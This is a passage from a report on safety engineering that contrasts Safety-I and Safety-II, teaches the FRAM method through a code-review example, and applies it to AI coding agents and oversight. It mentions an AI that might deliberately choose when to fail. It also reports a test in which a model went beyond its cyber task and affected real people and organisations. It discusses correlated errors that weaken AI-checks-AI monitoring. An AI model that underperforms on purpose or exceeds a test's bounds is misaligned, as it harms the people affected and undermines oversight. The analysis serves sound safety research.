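This is probably the weakest part of the case. Leveson argues that in complex engineered systems, serious accidents often have different causes from minor incidents. The belief that they share causes goes back to Heinrich's work on factory injuries, and it does not apply to a chemical plant or an aircraft. A refinery could spend ten years reducing tripping accidents and finger cuts without learning anything about how its tanks might explode.

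Safety-II has a partial answer to this. Some disasters grow out of everyday habits, such as skipping a check that is rarely needed, and a researcher can observe those habits beforehand. But the researcher has to know which habits to worry about. Hollnagel and colleagues tell organisations to "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure". In practice, this means keeping a list of possible disasters, which is where a hazard analysis such as STPA begins.

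### Whether more success means more safety

To conclude that studying success improves safety, one must also assume that when more things go right, fewer go wrong. This is true of the doses on the ward, because each dose is either right or wrong, but it isn't true in general. Leveson points out that a chemical plant can meet its production target every day while releasing more and more poison into a river. She concludes that nobody can judge whether work went right in terms of safety without first specifying which losses would count as going wrong.

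Hollnagel also holds that organisations cannot prevent failures by restricting how people vary their work, because the same variation produces successes. Leveson considers this far too sweeping. Pilots must keep the cockpit door locked, for example, and almost everyone is better off for it. The rule did contribute to disaster when a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, but hijacking is a more likely danger, and crews now have override codes.

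She agrees that people should be able to adapt, but argues that whether they can depends on the design of the system around them. They need to notice that something is wrong, get accurate information while there is still time to use it, and have a way to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The operators lost both their instruments and the power they needed to act, and their training and ingenuity could not make up for the loss.

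### The dispute over Safety-I

Leveson also denies that Safety-I exists and calls it a straw man. In 40 years of safety engineering, she has never met an engineer who thought that designers could foresee everything. Aerospace and defence engineers have worked since the 1950s to identify hazards and remove them from designs before accidents happen, so they do not merely react to failures. She calls her own version of this tradition Safety-III. Like STPA, it treats safety as a matter of control, and it counts managers and regulators as part of the system.

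Leveson is persuasive about aerospace, but she agrees with Hollnagel that people commonly explain accidents by failures and malfunctions, as he says they do under Safety-I, though she rejects the practice herself. The label also seems to fit much of what hospitals do after a patient comes to harm. Deutsch, Van and Mossburg (2022), in *Resilient Healthcare and the Safety-I and Safety-II Frameworks*, report that an adverse event there typically leads to a root-cause analysis, and then to a more standardised process. Safety-I therefore describes fairly well how many organisations habitually respond to accidents, although it is a poor description of safety engineering as a whole.

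In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) finds that the literature on all three approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree, and he uses risk science to fill the gap. This matters for Hollnagel's advice about frequent events because risk analysts usually consider how likely an event is together with how bad it would be, so they see little sense in choosing between frequency and severity.

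Despite the contrasting names, Hollnagel and his colleagues describe Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary, and expect organisations to keep many of their existing methods. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that strict protocols may suit tasks with well-established best practice and stable resources, while tasks under changing conditions call for more attention to how people adapt. Leveson finds the compromise exasperating, because Hollnagel attacks established practices for some 200 pages of his book and then recommends continuing them. The compromise is still hard to fault as practical advice for a hospital.

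### Trouble putting it into practice

Cooper's main complaint is that he found no peer-reviewed study showing whether the claims behind Safety-II and related approaches are valid, or whether these approaches reduce injuries. The closest thing to a test that he cites comes from Australian construction, where companies have measured positive safety activities since 1994. Researchers have rarely found a reliable link between those measures and injuries.

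He also compares two kinds of deep-sea fishing. In one, skippers alone decide when to stop, and they carry on as the weather worsens. In the other, crews follow formal safety rules, and the rate of fatal incidents is half as high. He treats this as a test of the two philosophies, but it isn't a very good one, because Hollnagel doesn't recommend that skippers ignore the weather to fill the hold.

Verhagen and colleagues are more sympathetic but report similar problems. Researchers have described everyday work in many hospitals, but often struggle to show that anything improved as a result. Hollnagel's book on FRAM advises organisations to "dampen" variability that is becoming uncontrolled, but the only method it explains is restricting what people do, which is the Safety-I remedy. Measurement is also a problem, because a hospital that judges a Safety-II project by its rate of adverse events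 is using the measure the project was supposed to replace, and there is no agreed alternative.

Verhagen and colleagues suggest that some earlier successes may count as indirect evidence for Safety-II. For example, a project in Michigan reduced bloodstream infections from catheters with a checklist, a supply cart and more authority for nurses. Standardisation is the obvious explanation, though they propose that the project also worked because each team adapted the checklist to its own ward. This may be true, but an after-the-fact explanation of a success is weak support for a theory, especially when the rival theory explains the same success.

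Safety-I is not clearly ahead of Safety-II in hospitals. In *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024) call the evidence for interventions based on past harm and error "mixed at best", but they also warn that enthusiasm is spreading Safety-II without rigorous evaluation. Aviation has a far better safety record, which Leveson credits to system safety engineering.

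The most practical advice from Verhagen and colleagues is to start small. A hospital already investigating an incident can ask what was ordinary about the case as well as what was unusual. Doctors who meet to review deaths and complications can add a few cases that carried similar risks and went well. Neither change requires many extra resources, and both provide some of the comparison that is missing when reviewers study only failures.

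### Ordinary runs and caught errors in AI systems

The debate over Safety-II has mostly concerned hospitals and other workplaces, so applying the idea to AI involves some extrapolation. But AI is easier to study in one respect, because software can record every command an agent runs and every file it changes, while most of what a nurse does goes unrecorded. A developer can therefore compare an agent's instructions with what it did over thousands of runs, without needing an observer.

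Logs of successful runs would give investigators the comparison group that the 20 medication errors lacked. If an agent repeatedly retried a blocked command before most of its harmful actions, investigators could check how often it does the same in harmless runs before setting an alarm to trigger on retries. Logs can also show how common a dangerous situation is. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, current tests can find situations that bring out a particular behaviour in a model, but can't show how likely those situations are in real use. Developers with access to real user data can measure the behaviour directly, and others can build realistic simulated users.

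Errors that reviewers catch are especially useful to study. When a programmer rejects an agent's faulty change, the agent has failed but the wider system has worked, so a register of harmful incidents would omit the case. A good record would describe the error, who noticed it, and whether they found it through a routine check or by luck. If most catches depend on one experienced reviewer who happens to read everything, the company should know that it relies on that person's informal habit.

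Caught errors can even be used to estimate how many got through, in much the same way that ecologists count fish. Suppose two reviewers independently examine the same batch of changes. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, including 24 that both find. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer finds 60% of all errors. The estimated total is then 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together they found 46, which leaves about four that neither saw. This estimate is probably too low, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to see tend to be hard for the other as well.

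*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) proposes a maturity model for the supervision of AI systems and examines where supervision works, where it fails, and where no existing method is enough. Records of caught errors would be good evidence for such an assessment if people keep reporting them. Leveson describes industries in which agencies rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Reports fell and serious accidents rose, because people hid the small events that others could have learned from. A company that praised its teams for few rejected changes could expect the same result.

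### Why a high success rate does not bound the worst case

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs without a serious failure. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so with 95% confidence the true failure rate is no higher than that. At that rate, which is still consistent with the test, a company whose agents perform a million tasks a day would have about 300 serious failures daily.

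The calculation is also valid only if future runs resemble past ones. Suppose an agent always fails in one situation, which arises once in 100,000 runs, and never fails otherwise. Its average success rate is 99.999%, and there is a 90% chance that a log of 10,000 runs doesn't contain the situation. But an attacker who discovers the situation can bring it about at will and make the agent fail every time. The average could be similarly misleading for a model that deliberately chose when to fail.

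A success rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs and each failure costs $100 to repair, the average cost is one cent per run. If it also causes a billion-dollar disaster once in ten million runs, that adds an average of $100 per run, which is 10,000 times as much. The developer will almost certainly not find such a disaster in the logs.

Limiting what an agent can do protects against such events better than a record of success does. An agent without write access to a customer database cannot delete it through that route, however unusual the situation. This is Leveson's approach of removing the hazard from the design. Ordinary logs can make it easier to apply by showing which permissions agents use in normal work, so that engineers can withdraw many of the others without disrupting the 9,999 runs that go right.

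## How a FRAM analysis is done

FRAM is a procedure for working out how a small change in one person's work affects everyone else's, which records of what people and machines usually do don't show on their own. The analyst describes a job as a set of functions, which are activities that each produce an outcome, and asks how everyday differences in one function's output affect the functions that depend on it. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, bases the procedure on four principles.

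### The four principles

FRAM shares its first two principles with Safety-II. The equivalence of success and failure means that both come about in much the same way, so even after an accident, a FRAM analyst begins by modelling how the activity normally goes.

The principle of approximate adjustments is that people and organisations keep adjusting their work to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments are rarely exact, but they are usually good enough, partly because people know what to expect from one another and can compensate.

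A single adjustment is rarely large enough to cause an accident, or even count as a mistake. But according to the principle of emergence, several adjustments can combine to produce an outcome, good or bad, that is out of proportion to any of them.

Functional resonance is Hollnagel's name for an unusually large effect that arises when the ordinary variability of several coupled functions combines, even though the variability of each function is too small to notice on its own.

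### How far the comparison with resonance holds

In physics, resonance is a large oscillation caused by small pushes at the right frequency, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. For a weight of mass m on a spring, pushed back and forth with a force of strength F, the size of the swing is

A = (F/m) / √((ω₀² − ω²)² + (γω)²),

where ω is the frequency of the pushes, ω₀ is the natural frequency of the weight and spring, and γ measures friction. When the two frequencies match, the first term under the root disappears and only friction limits the swing. If γ is a twentieth of ω₀, the weight then moves 20 times as far as it would under a steady push of the same strength.

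FRAM borrows two ideas from the physics of resonance: small contributions can have a large effect if they coincide, and damping can reduce that effect. The rest of the physics doesn't carry over. A team of programmers has no natural frequency, and problems on a Friday afternoon needn't build up over many repetitions. An analyst also has no formula for calculating the size of the effect in advance, as an engineer does for a footbridge.

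ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the UN's aviation agency, also compares FRAM with stochastic resonance, in which random noise lifts a weak signal above the level at which a device can detect it. The effect can happen all at once, so it is in some ways a closer match. Hollnagel prefers a separate name because people's adjustments are not random. People respond to one another in fairly regular ways, so an analyst has some hope of foreseeing how their adjustments will combine. The comparison is only an analogy, and an analyst still has to show for each system that the variations reinforce one another.

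### Functions and their six aspects

Before starting, the analyst decides whether to investigate a past event or assess what might happen. The first step is to list the functions. Hollnagel recommends beginning with four to six main ones and adding detail later, so that the team doesn't focus too much on one part of the job. Each function has a verb phrase as its name, such as "to triage a patient". People, organisations or machines may carry it out.

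Software code review is a small example. Before a programmer's change becomes part of a shared program, automated checks run the changed program on test cases, and a colleague reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. The three functions are to submit a change, to run automated checks, and to review the change. Suppose the checks produce a report of which tests passed and which new lines no test has run.

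An aspect is one of six ways in which a function connects to others. Here they are for the review.

| Aspect | Meaning | In "to review the change" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what the function transforms | The submitted change |
| Output | The result | The review decision |
| Precondition | What should be in place before the function starts | The check report |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | A reviewer who knows the program |
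| Control | What guides or regulates the function | The team's review guidelines |
| Time | When the function must happen, or for how long | The deadline for the next release |

Unlike a precondition, an input can start a function. The submitted change is an input because its arrival prompts the reviewer to begin. The check report is a precondition because reviewers who follow the guidelines wait for it. Analysts may disagree about such labels, but Hollnagel thinks this matters little as long as the item is in the model. Not every function needs all six aspects, but a model with only inputs and outputs is just a flow chart.

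Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an aspect of the other. The check report couples the automated checks to the review because it is the output of the checks and a precondition of the review.

*HOW TO BUILD A FRAM MODEL*, a guide on the method's website, requires every aspect to connect to another function. The analyst therefore adds a function that produces the review guidelines, "to write the guidelines", and two that provide the reviewer and the deadline, "to assign reviewers" and "to schedule the release". The model also needs a function that uses the review decision, "to merge the change" (add it to the shared program).

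The model would grow forever if the analyst had to describe every aspect of each new function. FRAM therefore distinguishes foreground functions, whose variability the analyst studies, from background functions, which the analyst assumes will stay constant during the activity. The guidelines may be bad, but they won't change during a half-hour review, so writing them is a background function and the model stops there. In a study of how the team's standards changed over two years, writing the guidelines would be a foreground function. Models can be small. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses four foreground functions and two background ones to model an AI coding agent.

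The rule about connections exposes unmatched connections, but a function that nobody has mentioned leaves none, so *HOW TO BUILD A FRAM MODEL* is too optimistic in stating that the rule ensures the analyst finds all the necessary functions. For example, if programmers usually send the reviewer a private message about the riskiest part of a change, and no one tells the analyst, the model can satisfy the rule without including that step.

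The analysis therefore depends heavily on the interviews. Hollnagel advises holding them at the workplace, if possible with two interviewers, and asking about routines instead of successes or failures. Useful questions include what signals that a task can begin, how time pressure affects it, and what people do when information is missing. In answer to the last question, a reviewer might admit to starting without the check report when it is slow to arrive, a practice not described in the guidelines.

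### Describing how outputs vary

In the second step, the analyst describes how each foreground function's output can vary. The simplest version uses timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise).

Precision depends on who receives the output. A precise output is what the next function needs, while an acceptable one needs some adjustment. An imprecise output is incomplete, wrong or misleading, so someone has to interpret or check it, which takes time from other work. For example, the description "fixes date handling" may be precise for a reviewer who wrote the old date code and imprecise for one who joined last week.

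A function's output may vary for internal reasons, such as a tired reviewer, or external ones, such as pressure from a customer. It may also vary because something the function depends on came late or in poor condition, which is how variability spreads through a FRAM model. Hollnagel suggests starting from the assumption that people's performance varies often and widely, organisations' performance varies slowly but widely, and technology is stable unless there is reason to think otherwise. The assumption about technology is doubtful for machine-learning models.

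Only variation that affects the output matters. If a reviewer reads the files in a different order every time but always reaches the same decision at the same speed, the analyst can ignore the varying order.

### One model, two afternoons

A FRAM model shows which couplings between functions could occur. It doesn't describe a particular situation or fix the order of the functions. An instantiation is the model with its couplings fixed for one situation. Analysts need an instantiation to examine whether variations combine. ICAO compares instantiations to the frames of a film.

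Suppose a programmer submits an 80-line change at 14:00 on a Tuesday. The check report is ready at 14:15, and the reviewer opens the change at 14:30. Every test has passed, but the report marks 12 new lines that no test ran. The reviewer reads these closely, sees that they mishandle dates in old customer records, and asks for a correction.

Now suppose the programmer submits the same change on a Friday at 15:45, with approvals for the next release due by 17:00. The description is shorter than usual and doesn't mention the old records. Many colleagues are submitting work too, so the checks are queued and the report won't be ready until 17:20. At 16:30 the reviewer stops waiting, reads the change for its general design, leaves the details to the checks, and approves it at 16:50. At 17:20 every test passes and the change merges automatically. The report marks the same 12 lines, but nobody opens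 it, because the review is over and no test has failed.

| Output | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted change | On time, precise | On time, acceptable |
| Check report | On time, precise | Too late, precise |
| Review decision | On time, precise | On time, imprecise |

Because the report was late, the reviewer replaced the missing information with an assumption about what the checks would catch. The review was still on time, but its output was imprecise. The coupling between the report and the review, which exposed the problem on Tuesday, never came into effect on Friday.

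A fuller description would also have pointed the reviewer to the old records, even without the report, and the reviewer could have waited until Monday if there had been no deadline. The late report, the brief description and the deadline were all ordinary variations for that team, and together they let the error through.

Every step in this example has an ordinary cause, such as the queue that delayed the report, so Hollnagel's term for such outcomes, "non-causal", is too strong here. But none of these causes would have been enough by itself, so an investigator who looked for one large cause would probably settle on the reviewer.

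The third step is to look for such combinations, including those in which one function absorbs another's variability. For example, a reviewer who knew the old records might have run the tests on their own computer at 16:30 and found the untested lines, which would have damped the effect of the late report. Hollnagel suggests starting with functions that have many couplings. The review has five incoming ones, so it is a natural place to look, but counting them only shows where variability might combine. The analyst still has to judge whether each coupling amplifies or damps the variability, and two analysts may disagree.

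Someone assessing risks in advance would do the same with invented situations. *PROSPECTIVE ANALYSIS*, another guide on the method's website, recommends working through several instantiations and says that choosing them takes a good understanding of the field, as it does in conventional risk assessment. The model would not help an analyst assess the risks of a busy Friday if the analyst never thought of that situation.

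### Monitoring and managing variability

The fourth step is to decide what to monitor and what to change. The software team could use its existing logs to count how often an approval comes before the check report. If this happens in 2% of reviews on most days and 40% before a release, the team has found a warning sign it can detect without waiting for something to go wrong.

More test servers would shorten the queue and so reduce the variation at its source. The team could also block a merge until someone has looked at the list of untested lines. A stricter rule that no review may start before the report arrives is less attractive, because on that Friday it would have kept the change out of the release, and a team under pressure might soon start granting exceptions.

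In *Introduction to FRAM*, managing variability includes amplifying the kind that leads to wanted outcomes, though people tend to think only of damping. For example, if a few reviewers run the tests themselves when the report is late, the team could encourage this by giving everyone a simple command for it.

According to ICAO, a FRAM analysis takes time even for experienced users, requires detailed information about the system, and produces diagrams that need explanation. ICAO considers the method better suited to systems already in operation than to those that exist only as a concept, and a poor choice for quick decisions during operations.

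### Putting numbers on a coupling

Hollnagel's guide describes FRAM as more qualitative than quantitative, mostly because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino, 2017) proposes a way to do so and applies it to runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway. The model has 24 functions, and three experts in air traffic management supplied the numbers.

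For timing, an output scores 1 if it is on time, 2 if too early, 3 if too late and 4 if it never comes. For precision it scores 1 if precise, 2 if acceptable, 3 if imprecise and 4 if wrong, a category that Patriarca and colleagues add for outputs completely different from what the next function expects. The score of a coupling is

V = T × P × a_T × a_P × e.

T and P are the timing and precision scores of the upstream output. The factors a_T and a_P are 2 if the coupling amplifies that kind of variation, 1 if it has no effect and 0.5 if it damps it. The last factor, e, represents the conditions in the situation, such as heavy traffic or tired staff. The analyst lists these conditions, rates how much variability each brings (1, 2 or 4) and how strongly it affects the upstream function (0, 0.5 or 1), and multiplies the two ratings. e is the average of these products, or 1 if the average is lower.

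The method gives the following for the coupling between the check report and the review, using invented ratings for the team. On Friday the report is late but precise, so T = 3 and P = 1. Lateness strongly affects the review, so a_T = 2, and a_P is left at 1. Two conditions affect the checks: a heavy load on the servers (rated 4, with an effect of 1) and a shortage of people to maintain them (rated 2, with an effect of 0.5). Then

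e = (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 2 = 2.5, and V = 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 2.5 = 15.

On Tuesday the report is on time, and neither condition adds variability, so e = 1 and V = 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

Patriarca and colleagues set their threshold for concern at 24, the score for an output that is late (3) and only acceptable (2), in a coupling that amplifies lateness (2), under conditions with a medium effect (2). Friday's 15 is below the threshold. But a fixed score doesn't reflect how the checks vary from one Friday to the next, so the researchers replace it with probabilities and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times and counts the results.

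In their tables, an output that experts label "too late" gets a timing score of 3 with probability 0.70, 1 with probability 0.15, 4 with probability 0.10 and 2 with probability 0.05. An output labelled "precise" gets a precision score of 1 with probability 0.70, 2 with probability 0.20, and 3 or 4 with probability 0.05 each. A coupling counts as critical if more than 5% of 1,000 draws exceed 24.

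There are only 16 combinations of scores, so the Friday result can also be worked out by hand. The other factors multiply to 5, which means that V exceeds 24 whenever T × P is at least 5. If timing and precision vary independently, the chances are:

- T = 3 and P is 2 or more: 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21
- T = 4 and P is 2 or more: 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03
- T = 2 and P is 3 or more: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

The total is 24.5%, so the coupling is critical on Friday. On Tuesday, with the label "on time", V exceeds 24 only if both scores are 4, which has a probability of 0.25%.

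In the runway study, for example, one coupling links radio communication between pilot and controller to the moment when the pilot starts to cross a runway. Its score never exceeded the threshold in the mildest of six scenarios, but exceeded it in 77% of draws in the worst, which combined a controller in poor condition with an outside disruption such as a blackout. Patriarca and colleagues concluded that the air traffic service should monitor everyday radio communication, for example whether controllers keep to standard phrases and whether everyone uses full call signs. This advice is sensible, though an experienced controller might have given it without these calculations.

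### What the scores can and cannot mean

The scores are ordinal, which means they rank outcomes without measuring the distance between them. Experts may agree that a late report is worse than a punctual one, but scoring them 3 and 1 doesn't mean that the late report is three times as bad. Multiplying the scores treats them as if they measured such ratios.

The numbers the experts choose can change the ranking of couplings. A report that is late and acceptable scores 3 × 2 = 6, while one that is on time but wrong scores 1 × 4 = 4. Many reviewers would rather have the late report, because a wrong report that arrives on time is easy to believe. If the experts had given "wrong" an 8 instead of a 4, the order of the categories would be the same, but the wrong report would score 8 and rank above the late one.

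Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of numbers. If one coupling is at least as bad as another in timing and precision, and its other factors are at least as high, it will score at least as high under any numbering that keeps the categories in order. The Friday coupling is worse than the Tuesday one in this sense. When one coupling is worse in timing and the other in precision, their ranking depends as much on the numbers chosen as on the work being analysed.

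The 24.5% is the chance that a score built from expert judgements exceeds a threshold also set by judgement, not the chance of a bad review. A software team could improve the timing probabilities by taking them from its logs, which record when each report arrived. Patriarca and colleagues call the method semi-quantitative and say that real data might help to validate it.

The more basic limitation is that the simulation doesn't carry variation from one function to the next. A coupling's score depends only on its own upstream output and the situation, so a late check report doesn't make the review decision less precise. Patriarca and colleagues look for resonance afterwards by finding chains of three or more functions linked by critical couplings. This shows where variable outputs are adjacent, but not whether they reinforce each other, as they did on Friday.

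*Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, by Hill and Slater, attaches data to the parts of a FRAM model so that a computer can run it. *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems* (2026) uses a specialised language model to generate a FRAM model, then converts it into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities that link them. Some researchers apply network measures to the couplings and test whether a model's predictions come true, which is a better way to check a model than judging how neat its formula is.

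### Software for drawing and checking models

Most analysts draw their models with the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV), a free program by Rees Hill. It shows each function as a hexagon with one aspect at each corner. The program draws a line between two hexagons only when an output of one function has the same name as an aspect of the other, and it puts a red ring around any aspect without a match. If the analyst types "check report" in one place and "test report" in another, two red rings appear instead of a line.

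Hollnagel wrote a companion program, the FRAM Model Interpreter, which checks whether a model is correctly built and connected. *THE FRAM MODEL INTERPRETER* reports that a basic version is now part of FMV. Other programs add quantitative analysis or simulation. For example, Grabbe and Du's *FRAMalyse* presents an open tool for measuring the characteristics of finished models. Large diagrams quickly become tangled, so an experimental version of FMV lets users fold several functions into one. *Introducing Hierarchical Grouping in the FRAM Model Visualizer Sandbox* gives the example of grouping code reviews and automated tests as "Quality Assurance". Such grouping makes a model easier to present, but here it would hide the coupling that mattered on Friday.

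These programs check a model's form. A model without red rings can still describe a job that nobody does.

### Drafts by language models

Large language models can now write the first draft of a FRAM model. In *How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM's to Generate Initial System Models*, Slater (2025) gives a language model a plain-English description of a process and has it produce a file that FMV can open. A description of making tea becomes ten functions with nine links between them. A second example, a ferry's departure, includes background functions such as the ship's standing orders. Slater sees no loss of rigour, because the file has the same format that experts used to write by hand.

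A model in the right format is not necessarily a good one, though. The tea model is a single line of functions in which each output is the next function's input, so by Hollnagel's criterion it is a flow chart. In the ferry model, dropping the moorings is a precondition for closing the bow doors, and an analyst would want to ask a crew whether they work in that order.

Sujan, Slater and Crumpton tested such drafts more critically in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* They asked Google's Bard to model emergency CT scans at an English hospital. Bard listed eight functions but left out how the patient gets from the emergency department to the scanner. One researcher who knew the process noticed the gap, and Bard then added three functions for the transfer. Many aspects were still not linked to another function, even after the researchers told Bard to link them all.

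The draft also left out a trade-off that makes the timing of scans vary. Radiologists must choose between assessing new requests and reporting on scans already taken, and may not want to be interrupted during a difficult case. Bard attributed variation mostly to errors, misunderstandings and failures to follow protocols, and recommended clearer protocols. Sujan and colleagues suspect that Bard is biased towards Safety-I because far more has been written from that point of view. When they told it to criticise its model as an experienced radiographer would, it did better and mentioned staff shortages, anxious patients and frequent changes to scan settings.

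ChatGPT produced 14 functions for aircraft movements at an airport, a subject in which the researchers had little expertise. In its draft, an aircraft receives clearance for take-off before it taxis to the runway. Controllers normally give that clearance once the aircraft is at or near the runway, a difference that is very important in a study of runway incursions. Sujan and colleagues warn that analysts who don't know the field may miss gaps.

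*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini by having each carry out STPA and FRAM without an analyst's help. Neither managed to apply systems thinking or build on its earlier answers. These results are weak evidence of what today's models can do, because the study used GPT-3.5 and an early Bard. Current models would probably make far fewer mistakes with missing links or the order of events.

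Even a more capable language model would produce a draft of work-as-imagined if it worked from procedures and manuals, because that is what they describe. In his prompt, Slater also asks how the system is "supposed to work". In a draft based on the software team's guidelines, every review would start after the check report, because the guidelines require it. The FRAM model would be tidy and complete, and the analyst would have no reason to ask whether reviews on Fridays follow that order.

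With better material, such as thousands of log entries to compare with the guidelines, a language model could point out that approvals often come before the report. This would be a draft of work-as-done, produced far faster than a person could write it. But the log would show only that the reviewer approved the change at 16:50 and that the report arrived at 17:20. Somebody would still have to interview the reviewer to find out that they were relying on the checks to catch the details.

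## Whether machine-learning models vary in the way FRAM assumes

FRAM analysts rely on talking to people to find out how their work varies. A reviewer who approved a change too early, for example, can explain why. For a machine, analysts usually start from a default assumption about how it varies. Hollnagel gives one default each for technology, people and organisations, and the one for technology may not hold for machine-learning models.

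### Hollnagel's defaults

| Who or what performs the function | Default assumption about its output | Internal reasons for variation | External reasons for variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | No significant variation | Workings too complicated for anyone to know fully; wear | Poor maintenance, overload, faulty sensors, misuse |
| People | Frequent and large variation | Fatigue, stress, time of day, habits of thought | Pressure from colleagues, the organisation's expectations |
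| Organisations | Slow but large variation | Communication, culture, memory of past events | Customers, regulators, supply of spare parts, weather |

The defaults also assume that a machine stays stable as long as it operates under the conditions its designers intended. They assume that people and organisations vary unless their working conditions are ideal, which they almost never are. An analyst who follows the defaults will therefore spend most of their time on people and organisations.

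Hollnagel divides functions this way for convenience and doesn't claim that the division has much theoretical depth.

Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues had to drop FRAM's assumption about technology when they modelled an AI coding agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They describe output that ranges from sound code to code with a security defect that looks like a reasonable design choice. The agent's written explanation may also be accurate or misleading, even without any intent to deceive. This variation has internal causes, such as random sampling and a helpfulness that overrides caution, and external ones, such as the wording of the task and the existing code that the agent reads.

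They conclude that the agent varies much as a person does, but at machine speed and scale, and without the accountability and awareness of the situation that restrain people. They based this judgement on public documents and did not observe any agents at work, but it still seems right. It matters for the analysis because, if they had kept the default, they would have looked for variation in the developers and reviewers and taken the agent's code as given.

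A model's output varies for at least five reasons, some of which have little in common with fatigue or hurry in a person, so calling an agent human-like does little to establish whether it varies in the way FRAM assumes.

### Five sources of variation in a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token that could come next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

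p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

T is the "temperature", a setting that the operator can usually choose. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0, the software draws the less likely one 12% of the time at T = 1 and 2% of the time at T = 0.5. One unusual draw can change an agent's command, and the result of that command affects the next one, so two runs of the same task can become very different.

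Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives an idea of how much a model's behaviour can vary between runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and some of the difference between runs may have had causes other than random sampling. At a rate of 21%, a tester who tried the task three times would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

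Engineers can remove most of this variation by having the software always pick the highest-scoring token. That makes the output repeatable but not necessarily correct, so a model that mishandles a date under this setting will do so every time.

Models also react to differences in wording that a person would ignore. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, found that adding an irrelevant remark about how much cats sleep to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Newer models may well cope with that particular remark. FRAM can represent the effect because it defines an output's precision by what the next function needs, but an analyst can't judge a prompt's precision by imagining how a colleague would read it.

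A third source of variation is uneven skill. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model "jagged" when it matches experts on many hard tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same word for its own coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code that serves models.

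Because the rates differ so much, an agent's overall record depends heavily on what people ask it to do. If a team assigned four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the success rate would be about 68%. If a new project reversed those proportions, the rate would fall to 36% without any change in the agents.

People have strengths and weaknesses too, but their colleagues usually know roughly what to expect. Someone who has watched an engineer solve a hard problem can normally trust that engineer with an easy one, whereas a jagged model that solves a hard problem may still fail at an easy one.

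An update can change a model's behaviour overnight for everyone who uses it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering or overly agreeable replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them. Even an improvement can disrupt the work around a model. Hollnagel explains that in a stable workplace, people's adjustments come to fit one another over time. A reviewer who knows that a model often gets dates wrong will check the dates first, and may keep doing so after an update fixes that problem but introduces a weakness with currencies.

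Copies of a model have the same parameters and so the same weaknesses. Even different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Shared errors do the most damage when one model checks another's work. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of all errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

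p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, 1% of problems get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. If the reviewers are two copies of a model that always overlook the same problems, 10% get past both, so the second review adds nothing.

A FRAM diagram can hide this problem, because two functions that run on the same model can fail together without being coupled in the diagram. The analyst can show the connection by adding a function such as "to supply the model", whose output is a resource for both. In a study that covers a model update, the added function would be a foreground function.

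None of FRAM's three defaults fits a machine-learning model well. The model's output can differ from one run to the next, as a person's does, but an update changes every copy at once, as a new policy does across a company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* suggests extending FRAM to cover functions that are neither human nor technological in the traditional sense. A new category would help, but an analyst would still need to record which kinds of variation are present, because they require different tests. Repeating a task 50 times shows how much random sampling changes the output, but it won't expose an error that the model makes every time.

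### When variation is useful

Safety-II values people's variability because it lets them cope with conditions that designers did not foresee. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, ask whether this view also suits systems that learn. They argue that AI makes a system more variable and less predictable, because the system changes in response to the results of its own actions. Safety-II seems to suit such a system, whose operators must handle behaviour that nobody specified. But Safety-II also increases uncertainty, because an organisation that trusts its people to cope will put less effort into prevention.

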